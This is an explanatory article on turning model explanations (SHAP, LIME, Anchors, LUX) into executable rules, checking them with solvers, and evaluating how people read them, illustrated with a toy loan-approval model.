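| Calibrated Explanations | An interval for the probability and for each weight |

None of these tools retrains the model. A bank that receives an explanation from an outside supplier can repeat the sampling if it has access to the model, but it needs the training data and the original settings to do bootstrap retraining.

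## Turning an explanation into rules that software can run

A bank that receives an explanation from a supplier may want its own software to apply it, for example to flag new applications that meet the same conditions. Software can store almost any explanation. The loan applicant's SHAP result fits on one line of JSON, a common text format for data:

`{"base": 0.425, "A": 0.1875, "B": 0.1875, "C": 0.10}`

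A program can read this line, sort the features and redraw the chart, but it can't use the line to decide on another applicant, because the line doesn't contain the contributions for other feature values. An executable explanation needs conditions or a formula that can be applied to new inputs. A formula that gives a score also needs a threshold, and conditions that don't cover every input need an instruction for handling the rest.

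### Three formats on eight applications

| Format | Applications that get a decision | Decisions that match the model |
|---|---|---|
| LIME's surrogate, approving at 0.5 | 8 | 6 |
| SHAP contributions | 0 | |
| The rule "if A = 1 and B = 1, approve" | 2 | 2 |

Software can run the surrogate as `0.075 + 0.25*A + 0.25*B + 0.20*C >= 0.5`. It is wrong only for the two applicants it scores at 0.525. To write this rule, a developer needs the intercept and, if the features are numerical, the bin edges.

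If software ran the SHAP values in the same way, starting from 0.425 and adding the contribution of each feature that a new applicant has, it would approve seven of the eight applications, five of them wrongly. The base value is an average over people with and without each feature, so someone without a steady income should usually get a negative contribution for it rather than zero.

The anchor is right about both applications it covers and gives no decision on the other six. A programmer has to add a default for those six, and the anchor's precision doesn't apply to that default. The obvious choice, "otherwise refuse", happens to reproduce the model exactly here. But if the rule is the one for an applicant with missed payments, "if B = 0, refuse", adding "otherwise approve" would grant loans to two people without a steady income whom the model refuses.

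### How LUX builds a rule

LUX was designed to produce executable rules. In the 2021 version, Bobek and Nalepa describe these steps:

1. Select the training rows nearest to the instance, taking some from each class.
2. Run the model on them and keep its probabilities as labels. A row might get "class 1 with 0.64" instead of "class 1".
3. Grow a decision tree on these rows, choosing each split by a version of information gain that uses the probabilities.
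4. Follow the instance down the tree and return its branch as the rule.
5. Calculate a certainty for the rule.

Information gain measures how much a split reduces entropy, which is 0 when every row belongs to one class and 1 for an even mix of two classes. For a set of rows X and a feature F with values v, LUX uses

H(X) = −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c), summed over the classes c

Gain(F) = H(X) − Σ P(F = v) H(X_v), summed over the values v

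X_v is the set of rows where F has the value v. In an ordinary decision tree, P(c) is the share of rows labelled c. In LUX, it is the model's average predicted probability of c over the rows, so a row whose probability is split between classes counts partly towards each of them.

In the loan model, with all eight applications as the neighborhood, this change lowers the gain from 0.311 to 0.047 for both A and B and raises it from zero to 0.030 for C. C has no gain with plain approve-or-refuse labels because a long account history never changes the decision. A LUX tree can therefore include a feature that affects only the score.

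The certainty of a rule with n conditions is

P(F₁ = v₁) × ... × P(Fₙ = vₙ) × accuracy of the leaf

The P terms allow for uncertain data, such as a sensor that reports "speed high with 0.5, low with 0.3, normal with 0.2". Bobek and Nalepa define each P term as the probability of observing that value in the data. But in their example of a machine that might break down, all three branches for speed have a probability of 0.94. The probabilities of three alternatives would have to add up to 1, so 0.94 looks more like a measure of how reliable the speed readings were. Under that interpretation, the rule "if speed is low and oil is low, crash risk" has a certainty of 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.67 = 0.59, where 0.67 is the leaf's accuracy.

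When the feature values are known exactly, the P terms are 1 and the certainty equals the leaf's accuracy. If we take that accuracy to be the average probability in the leaf, the loan rule "if A = 1 and B = 1, approve" gets a certainty of 0.80, the mean of 0.7 and 0.9. The same rule has a precision of 1.00, so a certainty of 0.80 doesn't mean that the rule is wrong in one case out of five.

A rule can also disagree with the model about the prediction it is meant to explain, as apparently happens in the 2021 example. LUX returns the rule "if x2 < 0.25 and x1 >= 0.30, class 1" with a leaf value of 0.87. The explained point, at x1 = 1, x2 = 0, satisfies this rule, but Bobek and Nalepa's discussion of the LIME chart gives it a probability of 0.52 for class 0. The rule also assigns class 1 to a nearby training row, at x1 = 0.94, x2 = 0.01, to which the model gives only 0.48 for class 1. Running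 the model and the rule once each on the explained point would reveal the disagreement.

### From a tree to HeaRTDroid

LUX can export the whole tree as an XTT2 table, a decision table with one row per rule and a certainty at the end of each row. The text version of the table is in a language called HMR, which the HeaRTDroid engine runs. According to SourceForge's *HeaRTDroid* (2017), the engine works on Android devices and desktop computers and is free software under the GNU General Public License. HeaRTDroid's tutorial shows how to call the engine from Java and how to create models in a visual editor.

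PyPI's *LUX (Local Universal Rule-based Explainer)* prints a complete export for one iris flower. LUX built the tree from a neighborhood of 20 flowers, and the export contains three rules:

| Condition on petal length | Class | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.05 | 0 | 0.958 |
| At least 3.05 and below 5.15 | 1 | 0.840 |
| At least 5.15 | 2 | 0.983 |

The function "justify" returns only the last of the three rules, which is the one for the explained flower. The function "to_HMR" returns all three, with the definitions HeaRTDroid needs. LUX's reference page also lists "predict", which runs the fitted tree in Python, so a user can test the rules without installing HeaRTDroid.

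The exported file does not limit the rules to the neighborhood. It allows petal lengths from −100,000 to 100,000, so the engine would accept a petal length of −50 and assign it to class 0 with a certainty of 0.958. Anyone who deploys such a file should add the neighborhood's range as a condition, or at least have the software reject values outside that range.

Bobek and Nalepa suggest another kind of safeguard, combining the exported rules with rules from domain experts. If LUX produces a rule that water boils at a certain temperature and pressure, an extra rule based on physics can exclude impossible combinations. This is a practical advantage of executable explanations over bar charts, which can't be combined with such rules.

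The certainties need care when they enter the engine. XTT2 uses certainty factors, which run from −1 to 1, whereas probabilities run from 0 to 1. Bobek and Nalepa convert a probability p with

cf = 2p − 1

They state that this conversion "does not have any formal basis" and only captures an intuition. It can produce odd results for long rules. If a rule has three conditions, each with a reading that is 0.8 reliable, and a leaf accuracy of 0.9, its certainty is 0.8³ × 0.9 = 0.46 and its certainty factor is −0.08. Certainty-factor systems treat a negative value as evidence against the conclusion, even though the leaf is right nine times in ten. In the iris export, the readable rule and the HMR file contain the same number, 0.983, so users should check which scale the engine uses before they set a cut-off.

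### The 2021 test and later versions

In the 2021 test, which used one synthetic dataset, LUX had better average stability, but its stability varied widely. Bobek and Nalepa attribute this variation to regions where the two classes mix, and possibly to a neighborhood that was too large. They found the same pattern when they compared explanations of a support vector machine and a set of boosted trees trained on the same data. A good average is little help to someone whose case is in one of the unstable regions, which are close to the decision boundary, where people are most likely to ask for an explanation.

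Bobek and Nalepa (2023), in *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)*, redesigned the method. The new version multiplies each feature's information gain by its average SHAP importance, so the tree tends to split on features that SHAP also ranks highly. It can split on a combination of two features, as in "x2 < 1.00 × x1 + 12.36", which describes a sloping boundary in one condition instead of many single-feature conditions. It also selects dense clusters of real training rows and generates few artificial ones, to avoid what Bobek and Nalepa call phantom branches, which rest entirely on artificial data. They found many such branches in trees from LORE and from EXPLAN, a similar tool.

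A comparison on 57 real datasets ranked the new version of LUX against LORE, EXPLAN and Anchors on each measure, with 4 as the best rank. LUX's average rank for fidelity was 3.40, against 2.54 for LORE, 2.47 for EXPLAN and 1.58 for Anchors. It also had the simplest rules. These differences were statistically significant. LUX led in stability too, at 3.31 against 2.88 for Anchors, but that difference was not significant. LUX and Anchors tied on coverage at 2.93. The tools did not differ significantly in how often the rule gave the right class for the explained instance itself.

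LUX's developers reported these results themselves. The rows for "consistency" and "SHAP consistency" have the same eight numbers, although the first measure compares explanations of the same instance and the second compares the tool's features with SHAP's. At least one row is probably a copying error.

Bobek and Nalepa (2025) present Local Universal Rule-based eXplainer (LUX) as a tool mainly for tabular data. Its reference page gives conflicting defaults for sloping splits: the function's signature has "oblique=True", but the description below it gives the default as False. The page also gives conflicting defaults for "oversampling", which controls whether LUX adds artificial rows. Users who need a repeatable export should set both options themselves.

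### When local rules contradict each other

The branches of a single tree never overlap, so each input follows exactly one rule. When a bank collects rules from many separate explanations and runs them together, an input may match more than one.

Suppose a tool explains the decision on our applicant using only the four applications with no missed payments, and returns "if A = 1, approve", which is always right among those four. The tool then explains the decision on a refused applicant with a steady income, missed payments and a long history, and returns "if B = 0, refuse", which is right everywhere. The refused applicant meets the conditions of both rules, which give opposite decisions. This happens because the first rule omits its restriction to applicants with no missed payments.

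HeaRTDroid grew out of an older engine called HeaRT. According to its documentation, HeaRT's inference assumes a system without conflicts, and the system's designers should resolve any conflicts beforehand. Rules written by experts might meet this condition, but rules collected automatically from hundreds of explanations probably won't. In a set of slides, Mozolewski (2026) warns that such rules frequently overlap and contradict each other on new data. He proposes merging them into one surrogate with an explicit procedure for settling conflicts.

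The simplest procedure is to apply the rule with the higher certainty. In the loan example, the approving rule has a certainty of 0.80, calculated as before from the average probability. The refusing rule has a certainty of 0.70, because the model's average score for people with missed payments is 0.30. The software would apply the approving rule, and the bank would lend to someone whom its model rejects.

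*Prolog-based agnostic explanation module for structured pattern classification* (Nápoles, Hoitsma and colleagues, 2021) turns each training case into a rule in Prolog, a logic programming language. The method first replaces numbers with words such as "low" or "high" and records how well each word fits the number. Each rule also gets a confidence value that measures how far it avoids conflict with the other rules, whereas the certainty in LUX depends on one branch of one tree and takes no account of other rules. A user can then ask which values certain features would have needed for a different outcome.

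### A score for contradictions

Bobek and Mozolewski (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations*, measure how strongly each local rule contradicts the rules of nearby instances. Two rules contradict each other if they predict different classes and overlap enough among the k nearest neighbors of the instance. For such a pair,

overlap = neighbors that satisfy both rules / neighbors that satisfy at least one

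disagreement = overlap × (0.5 + 0.3F + 0.2P)

F measures how much the two rules' features overlap, and P depends on the confidence of their predictions. Both range from 0 to 1. A rule's CC-EDU score is the sum of its disagreements with the contradicting rules in the neighborhood, divided by the number of neighbors.

When the neighborhood is all eight applications, two satisfy both loan rules and six satisfy at least one, so the overlap is 0.33. The rules share no features, so F is 0 and the disagreement is between 0.17 and 0.23, depending on P.

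Bobek and Mozolewski reduce the score by narrowing rules that are too general. They take the cases where two contradicting rules overlap, find the single feature and cut point that best separate the conflicting predictions, and add that split to the rule as a condition. The rule must still cover the instance it explains.

They tested this with LUX rules on six datasets, averaging over many neighborhood sizes and settings:

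| Dataset | Score before | Score after | Reduction | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.0068 | 0.0059 | 13.0% | 0.777 | 0.772 |
| Iris | 0.0218 | 0.0189 | 13.5% | 0.876 | 0.886 |
| German borrowers | 0.0250 | 0.0226 | 9.6% | 0.805 | 0.806 |
| Sonar | 0.0572 | 0.0540 | 5.7% | 0.639 | 0.642 |
| Pima diabetes | 0.0245 | 0.0217 | 11.3% | 0.846 | 0.842 |
| Wine | 0.0169 | 0.0152 | 10.4% | 0.546 | 0.546 |

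The average reduction was 10.6 percent, so about nine-tenths of the measured contradiction remained. Bobek and Mozolewski argue that narrowing a rule can never raise its score, but their formula doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a rule covers ten neighbors, and a contradicting rule covers two of those ten and no others. The overlap is 2/10. If the new condition leaves the first rule with two neighbors, one of them shared, the rules cover three neighbors between them and the overlap rises to 1/3. The score fell on average in all six datasets, so such cases can't have outweighed the reductions.

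The repair would also fail on the loan rules. Both applications in the overlap have missed payments, and the model refuses them. The approving rule needs the condition "B = 1", but B doesn't vary within the overlap, so no cut point there can produce that condition. The method would also have to use applications outside the overlap.

Bobek and Mozolewski conclude that narrowing the rules preserves their "fidelity", because the score hardly changed. But they measure fidelity as the F1 score between the rules' combined predictions and the true labels in the data, not the model's predictions. If the rules correctly classify a flower that the model misclassifies, the score goes up even though the rules disagree with the model. The experiment therefore shows that the rules stayed about as accurate as before, but not whether they stayed as faithful to the model. Ordinary classifiers usually do well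 on the wine dataset, so the low score there also suggests a problem with running local rules together.

Their second test used a shearer, a machine that cuts coal in a mine. A random forest predicted the machine's operating state, such as cutting to the left or standing still, from sensor readings, and LUX extracted rules that explained the forest. Mining experts had already written rules for the same states. When a LUX rule contradicted an expert rule, the program could narrow only the LUX rule. The average score fell 69 percent, from 0.0297 to 0.0092, and F1 rose by 15 percent.

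This result is good for an operator who wants a reliable set of rules, but it could be harmful for someone checking the forest. A LUX rule that contradicts the experts may describe the forest poorly, or it may correctly show that the forest has learned something wrong. Narrowing the rule removes the contradiction in both cases, but in the second it also hides the forest's error. An auditor should run the forest on the cases in the overlap before changing any rule.

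### Sufficient reasons

All the rules so far come from samples, so an exception can always lie among the inputs that the tool didn't try. A sufficient reason comes with a proof instead. For a model that assigns class(x) to the instance x, a set of features S is sufficient if

class(z) = class(x) for every input z with zᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S

S is a sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation, if it is sufficient and removing any feature would make it insufficient. S is "smallest" only in this sense, so another sufficient reason for the same prediction may have fewer features.

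A simple algorithm finds one by deletion:

1. Start with S as the set of all features.
2. Pick a feature i in S that hasn't come up yet.
3. Ask whether any input matches the instance on the rest of S and gets a different class.
4. If there is none, remove i from S. If there is one, keep i.
5. Repeat until every feature has had its turn.

The third step needs a solver, a program that takes a set of logical or arithmetic constraints and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. Someone first has to translate the model into these constraints. The loan model needs only one, 0.2 + 0.5AB + 0.2C < 0.5, which holds when the model's output is "refuse".

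For our applicant, the algorithm might try dropping C first. It fixes A = 1 and B = 1 and has the solver search for an application that the model refuses. The solver proves that there is none, so the algorithm drops C. Next it tries dropping A, which leaves only B = 1 fixed. The solver finds the application 0, 1, 1, which the model refuses with a score of 0.4, so the algorithm keeps A. It also keeps B, because the model refuses 1, 0, 1. The sufficient reason is A = 1 and B = 1, the same rule that Anchors returned, but now with a proof that it has no exceptions.

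The explanation can depend on the order in which the algorithm tries to remove features. The applicant 0, 0, 1 has neither a steady income nor a clean payment record, and either fact alone is a sufficient reason for refusal. The algorithm returns "B = 0" if it removes A first, and "A = 0" if it removes B first. A bank that gave the applicant only one of these reasons would leave her thinking that fixing it might be enough.

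Logic can also express relations that a table of features can't. *Logical Explanations for Deep Relational Machines Using Relevance Information* (Srinivasan, Vig and Bain, 2018) explains individual predictions of a neural network with clauses such as "a train is eastbound if it has a car that is short and closed". These clauses approximate the network in a small region, so they don't have the guarantee that a sufficient reason has.

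### Logical audits of Anchors and LIME

The same solver query can audit an explanation from any tool. The auditor fixes the values of the features that the explanation names and asks the solver for an input with a different class. If the solver finds one, the explanation is insufficient. If it proves that none exists, the auditor can run the deletion algorithm on the named features to check for redundant ones.

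The earlier rule "if the applicant owns a business, approve" would fail because the solver would return an owner with business debts. LORE's possible rule for the loan model, "if A = 1 and B = 0, refuse", would pass, but the deletion algorithm would remove the condition on A.

LIME doesn't return a rule, so an auditor has to make one by fixing the features shown in its bar chart. For our applicant, the rule passes if the chart shows A and B. It also passes if the chart shows all three features, though C is redundant. It fails if the chart shows only one. The result therefore depends on how many bars the user requested, and that number isn't meant to indicate sufficiency.

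In 2019, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva audited Anchors and LIME explanations of boosted trees in this way. On most of their datasets, the explanations were inadequate for the vast majority of instances when checked against every possible input.

That last condition makes the standard hard to meet. Anchors allows a rule some exceptions, but here a single exception anywhere fails the audit. The exception may also be impossible in practice, like the artificial flowers in the iris example. Auditors can exclude such inputs by adding constraints, if they know which combinations cannot occur. A failed audit shows that an exception exists and what it looks like, but not whether it is common. In the business example, the exception is a typical owner, so the failure is serious.

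### Features that affect the score but not the class

Huang and Marques-Silva criticize SHAP for giving credit to irrelevant features, meaning those that appear in no sufficient reason for the predicted class. In the loan model, C is in no sufficient reason for our applicant's approval, yet SHAP gives it a credit of 0.10.

The usual reply to this objection is that SHAP explains the score, which C does raise. That reply is sufficient in this case, because if SHAP explained the decision itself, with 1 for approve and 0 for refuse, A and B would get 0.375 each and C would get zero.

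The reply doesn't cover models whose only output is the decision. Suppose a bank approves every small loan, and approves a large loan if the applicant has a steady income and either a guarantor or collateral. An applicant asks for a large loan and has all three. Her approval has two sufficient reasons, "steady income and guarantor" and "steady income and collateral". The size of the loan is in neither, because she would get a loan of any size. With all 16 combinations as background, the base value is 0.6875 and the SHAP contributions are:

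| Feature | Contribution | In a sufficient reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income | +0.35 | Yes |
| Large loan | −0.15 | No |
| Guarantor | +0.06 | Yes |
| Collateral | +0.06 | Yes |

The irrelevant feature has more than twice the weight of two relevant ones. The weights are correct, because SHAP compares the applicant with the average, and asking for a large loan lowers an average applicant's chances. But someone who used the chart to pick the two facts that secured her loan would choose her income and the size of the loan, which together don't guarantee approval. SHAP is better for finding out how the applicant differs from the average, but finding out what was enough for the decision requires a sufficient reason.

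### Running time and rule length

Exact methods translate the model into constraints, so they need access to the model itself. A bank that can only send applications to a supplier's model and read the answers has to rely on samples instead.

If the software has access to the model, the effort depends on the type of model. A single decision tree is quick to check because the software only has to see whether all the leaves compatible with the fixed values have the same class. In a large collection of trees or a neural network, the parts interact, and in the worst case the solver's running time grows exponentially with the size of the model. Trying every input doesn't avoid the problem, since 30 yes/no features with 5 of them fixed still leave 33.5 million inputs to check. Running the solver on the small tree that LUX returns would be fast, but the proof would apply only to that tree, not to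 the model.

The heuristic methods also become computationally demanding as the data grow. For each explanation, LUX has to compute SHAP values, select a neighborhood and cluster the training data, which Bobek and Nalepa note takes a lot of time and memory on large datasets. The work for the contradiction score grows with nk²d, where n is the number of rows, k the number of neighbors and d the number of features. For 10,000 rows, 100 neighbors and 20 features, that is about 2 billion steps. If the neighborhood is the whole dataset, the number of steps rises to about 20 trillion.

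A proven rule may also be too long to read. Mozolewski's slides report a median of six features per rule and a coverage of 12 percent for one method that extracts rules without proving them. A proven rule can need many more features. Suppose a model approves anyone who meets at least 15 of 20 criteria. For an applicant who meets exactly 15, the only sufficient reason lists all 15. For one who meets 18, any 15 of those 18 form a sufficient reason, so there are 816 of them. If each criterion is met by 80 percent of applicants, independently of the others, a rule that requires only six of the criteria has a precision of 0.956.

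## Choosing a format for the reader and recording the result

A loan officer with a queue of applicants might do better with the six-criterion rule, which is right 95.6 percent of the time, than with a proven rule that has 15 criteria. That depends on how officers use the rule. Researchers study this by showing people explanations and asking them to predict the model's output for other cases. According to Ma's survey of work up to May 2022, few such studies had looked at rules compared with feature weights and examples.

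### Predicting a model from rules and from weights

Ribeiro and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2018 with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students looked at ten predictions without explanations, then tried to predict the model's output for ten new cases. They did the same after seeing one explanation and again after seeing two. The researchers told them to answer only if they were very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

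| Explanations seen | Incomes: cases answered | Incomes: answers right | Re-arrests: cases answered | Re-arrests: answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 54.8% | 63.5% | 83.1% |
| One LIME explanation | 89.2% | 68.3% | 55.4% | 98.1% |
| One Anchors rule | 43.1% | 100.0% | 24.6% | 97.8% |
| Two LIME explanations | 78.5% | 89.9% | 63.1% | 72.9% |
| Two Anchors rules | 62.3% | 87.4% | 45.4% | 95.8% |

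Rules made the students more selective. After seeing one rule about incomes, they answered fewer than half of the cases and got all of those right. They took 13 seconds per case with rules, compared with 28.5 with LIME. In a further test with a model that answers questions about pictures, 93 and 99 percent of their answers were right with rules, compared with 58 and 76 percent with LIME.

Multiplying the share of cases the students answered by the share of those answers that were correct gives a different ranking. With one LIME explanation, the students predicted about 61 percent of all the income cases correctly and 28 percent wrongly, and left 11 percent unanswered. With one rule, they predicted 43 percent correctly and none wrongly, and left 57 percent unanswered. They gave more correct answers in total with LIME in all six comparisons, including the two with pictures. Rules therefore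 suit someone who can run the model whenever the rule doesn't apply. Someone who has to guess every time may get more cases right with LIME, but also more wrong.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, removed the "I don't know" option because that option favors narrow explanations. They also chose cases so that the model was wrong as often as it was right, so participants couldn't succeed by guessing the true answer. The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They completed 39 tests and gave 2,166 responses.

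In one kind of test, participants studied 16 cases with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations added and predicted the output for the new cases again. In the other kind, they predicted the model's output for an altered copy of a case, first without an explanation of the original case and then with one. The table gives the change in accuracy for both kinds of test combined, in percentage points with 95 percent intervals.

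| Data | Accuracy before | Change with LIME | Change with Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 70.7% | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Film reviews | 62.7% | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +1.7 ± 9.4 |

Only LIME's gain on the income data was statistically significant (p = 0.014), meaning that a change that large would occur in about 1.4 percent of such experiments if LIME had no effect. But Hase and Bansal tested five methods on two datasets. If none of the methods worked, the chance of getting a p-value that low in at least one of ten independent comparisons would be about 13 percent. The results also don't establish that LIME beats Anchors, since the difference between their gains on the income data is only about as large as its standard error. And the gain may not carry over to LIME's own charts, which leave out the intercept that participants saw.

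One of their film reviews shows the problem with using rules in a test where everyone has to answer. The model rated "a bittersweet film" as positive, and the rule's only condition was that the word "bittersweet" occurs. The altered copy replaced that word with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and did not help with the prediction. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 responses to this item were right.

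### What people prefer and what they read correctly

In the 2018 test, 21 of the 26 students preferred rules to LIME, and 24 expected to be more precise with rules. The other two expected the opposite but were also more precise with rules. But in Hase and Bansal's study, participants rated LIME higher than Anchors on average, at 5.4 against 5.0 out of 7 for incomes and 4.8 against 3.9 for film reviews. So not everyone prefers rules, even among students with similar training.

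The ratings were also a poor guide to whether an explanation helped. For the income data, a one-point increase in rating, from 4 to 5, was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points. A combined display of four explanations got some of the highest ratings, but it raised accuracy on incomes by just 0.3 points, well within the margin of error. A bank that asks its staff which chart they find clearest will therefore learn which one they like, but not necessarily which one makes them more accurate.

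*User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (Bobek, Rak and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 39 people about a model that classifies mushrooms as edible or inedible. The participants were 13 mushroom experts, 8 computing students and 18 students of social sciences and humanities. They thought aloud while looking at slides with SHAP and LIME charts, Anchors rules, counterfactuals and descriptive statistics.

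Students could reorder the slides and discard any that didn't help, but none discarded the rules. Most left the rules at the end as a summary, and four from the social sciences and humanities moved them forward because they found them readable and useful. Students without a technical background still rated the explanations as a whole rather difficult and rather incomprehensible. Most people in all three groups considered the explanations the hardest data visualizations they had ever seen.

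The mushroom experts judged the data more than the charts. When a chart conflicted with what they knew, they stopped interpreting it, and some talked about fungal biology instead. Several students trusted the model over their own knowledge. Experienced loan officers might behave like the mushroom experts and pay little attention to even a faithful explanation of a bad model.

*Dataset resulting from the user study on comprehensibility of explainable AI algorithms* (Bobek, Korycińska and colleagues, 2024) contains the interview transcripts, the slides and the students' answers to three classification problems. Anyone can score those answers, but the students had seen every format before answering, so the scores can't show which format helped. The LIME slide was also unusual because it showed weights averaged over many mushrooms instead of explaining one prediction. The study is better evidence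 of how people react to explanations than of which format they read correctly. Two of the researchers, Bobek and Nalepa, also developed LUX, which returns rules.

Bobek and Mozolewski write that experts and users "strongly prefer" explanations with explicit decision logic. Even if this is right, an experiment with 200 people suggests that preferring an explanation doesn't always mean understanding it. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed participants one of two simple models and four types of explanation. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it supported and another about something it didn't specify. For example, a counterfactual describes a change that would alter the prediction but doesn't specify which feature matters most.

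Participants in Xuan and colleagues' study understood feature importance and pictures of the decision boundary best. They were also most likely to read unsupported information into those two formats, and those who did were more confident than those who recognized the limits. The study used logistic regression and a decision tree, which people can inspect directly, so the mistakes didn't come from unfaithful explanations. It didn't test if-then rules, but the result suggests asking readers two questions about any format, one they can answer from the output and one they can't. For the loan applicant's SHAP chart, the second could be "What would she score without a steady income?"

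Professional data scientists have this problem too. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) reports interviews with 11 data scientists at work and a survey of 197 others about SHAP and the charts of InterpretML's additive models. They tended to trust the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

### Adding uncertainty or a written summary

Little is known about whether readers do better when an explanation includes its uncertainty. Förster and colleagues found only early work on communicating uncertainty to users. They also note that people rely on unreliable AI systems and ignore dependable ones. Adding an interval to the explanation could help with either mistake, or readers could ignore it.

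The wording probably matters, because "confidence" and "certainty" have several meanings here. According to Bobek and colleagues, the rule slide in the mushroom study gave 97.2 percent as the certainty that the model would predict "edible". A reader could easily take this as the chance that the mushroom is safe to eat. The figure was the rule's precision, so a safer wording would be "the model predicted 'edible' for 97.2 percent of the sampled mushrooms with these features".

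A language model can turn SHAP values into a paragraph, so the reader doesn't have to read a chart, but this adds another step that can go wrong. For the loan applicant, a correct version would be: "Compared with the average application, your steady income and your payment record each added about 19 points to your score, and your long account history added 10." Software can check the sign, size and order of each number against the SHAP output. Added claims are harder to catch, such as "people with steady incomes repay more reliably", which may be true but isn't in the SHAP values. The sentence "without a steady income you would have scored 71" is wrong because it just subtracts the 19 points from her score, while the model gives her 40 without that income. The safest approach is to send the original values with the text and to run the model to check any claim about what would have happened.

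### Matching the format to the task

| Task | Format to start with | Check before using it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out why a score is unexpected | Contributions from a chosen baseline | Does the baseline match the question? |
| Telling an applicant what would change the outcome | Counterfactual | Does the model change its decision on the altered application? |
| Comparing decisions with a written policy | If-then rule | On which real cases do the model and the policy differ? |

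Suppose our applicant closes her old account and her score falls from 0.9 to 0.7. An analyst who wants to know why should use her earlier application as the baseline. C then gets −0.20 and the other two features get zero. With the average application as the baseline, A and B get 0.1875 each and C gets −0.10. These values are also exact, but they explain why her score differs from that of the average application, not why it fell.

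Changing one feature at a time may not be enough to get a refused applicant approved. The earlier applicant with neither a steady income nor a clean payment record (A = 0, B = 0, C = 1) needs both, so the bank should run the model on a counterfactual that changes both features before giving it to her.

For the third task, suppose the bank's written policy requires a long account history. The SHAP chart for the approved applicant shows a positive contribution from that history, which might look like compliance. The rule "if A = 1 and B = 1, approve" doesn't include account history, so a policy officer would look for approved applicants without a long history. There is one, with a score of 0.7. A rule for one case can't prove compliance, so the officer should still compare the policy with the model on all recent applications.

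The law also affects the choice of format. Under Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people subject to fully automated decisions with significant effects can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the explanation must cover the procedure and principles actually applied, in a form the person can understand, and that a complex formula isn't enough. The court suggested that saying how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give refused applicants the specific principal reasons, or tell them that they can request them. Under its official commentary, these must be factors the lender actually considered, but lenders needn't explain how each one counted. A checked counterfactual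 comes closest to the EU standard, and negative contributions can help to identify the reasons for a US notice. The conditional version of SHAP is risky for that purpose, since it can attribute part of the result to a feature the model never used. To meet either set of rules, whatever the format, someone still has to put the output into accurate words and make sure that it reflects the decision actually taken.

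### A record that another person can check

A chart or rule pasted into the bank's files is hard to verify a year later. The record below has enough detail for another person to repeat the calculation. It covers two explanations for the original applicant, both worked out by hand from all eight applications.

| Field | SHAP contributions | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | f = 0.2 + 0.5AB + 0.2C, approve at 0.5 or more | Same |
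| Instance | A = B = C = 1 | Same |
| Output and scale | Predicted probability of approval, 0.9 | Decision: approve |
| Tool and version | Shapley formula, by hand | Comparison of all possible rules, by hand |
| Baseline | All eight applications, equally weighted; base value 0.425 | None |
| Sampling distribution | Hidden features take values from the baseline, regardless of the known ones | Eight applications, equally weighted |
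| Number of samples | All 8 inputs | All 8 inputs |
| Seed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Other settings | None | Precision threshold 0.95 |
| Result | A 0.1875, B 0.1875, C 0.10 | If A = 1 and B = 1, approve |
| Faithfulness | Removal score 1 (features set to zero one at a time) | Precision 1.00, coverage 0.25 |
| Sampling uncertainty | None | None |
| Retraining uncertainty | A ranks above C in about 97 of 100 models | Same rule in about 95 of 100 models |

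The last row assumes the same variation between retrained models as before. The rule changes if the coefficient of AB falls below 0.3, because A and B are then no longer enough for approval. It also changes if the coefficient of C rises to 0.3 or more, because C is then enough by itself and covers more applications. Each of these coefficient changes is a shift of two standard deviations, with a probability of about 2.3 percent.

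For a real model, the first field should identify the exact model file used for the decision, since "the credit model" may refer to a different model after the next update. The baseline field should contain a copy of the rows the tool used, because a description such as "a sample of 2025 applicants" isn't enough to reproduce a base value. If a language model wrote the summary, the record should also include its name, version and instructions.

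Some tools fill in part of the record automatically. In the iris example in its documentation, Alibi stores the explainer's name, the precision threshold (0.95) and the percentiles it used to bin the features (25, 50 and 75). The threshold is a setting, but it is easy to mistake for a result because the documentation describes it as a "minimal confidence". The precision Alibi measured was 0.984.

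The seed in the example is "None", so another run could return a different rule. Readers also need the training data to work out the cut points from the percentiles. The printed part of the settings omits the version numbers of the model and Alibi. Readers could have traced the error in the printed coverage more easily if they had Alibi's version number.

The record covers only some of what makes an explanation good. Nauta and colleagues (2023), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, list twelve properties, which they used to review more than 300 papers that introduced explanation methods:

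| Properties | Where to find them |
|---|---|
| Correctness, completeness | The record's faithfulness field, which usually covers correctness better |
| Consistency | Seed, number of samples and versions, if someone repeats the run |
| Confidence | The uncertainty fields |
| Contrastivity (whether the explanation distinguishes this outcome from others) | Partly in the baseline and output fields |
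| Continuity (whether similar inputs get similar explanations) | Not in the record; requires explaining nearby inputs |
| Compactness, composition, covariate complexity (size, layout, and how complicated the features are) | Visible in the explanation itself |
| Context, coherence, controllability (relevance to the user, agreement with what the user knows, and whether the user can adjust the explanation) | Only a test with readers can show these |

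They found that one in three papers offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few convincing-looking examples, and that one in five tested explanations with users. "Confidence" in their list means information about the probability or uncertainty of either the model's prediction or the explanation itself, so a predicted probability under a chart could count. The record puts the model's 0.9 under "Output and scale" and the explanation's own uncertainty in separate fields.

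Research on that second kind is still sparse. When Förster and colleagues searched for papers on uncertainty, 60 of the 923 results came from their search on explanation methods, compared with 241 for data and 196 for models. The explanation search used the terms "fidelity" and "faithfulness", so some of the 60 may be about how well explanations match a model rather than how much they vary.
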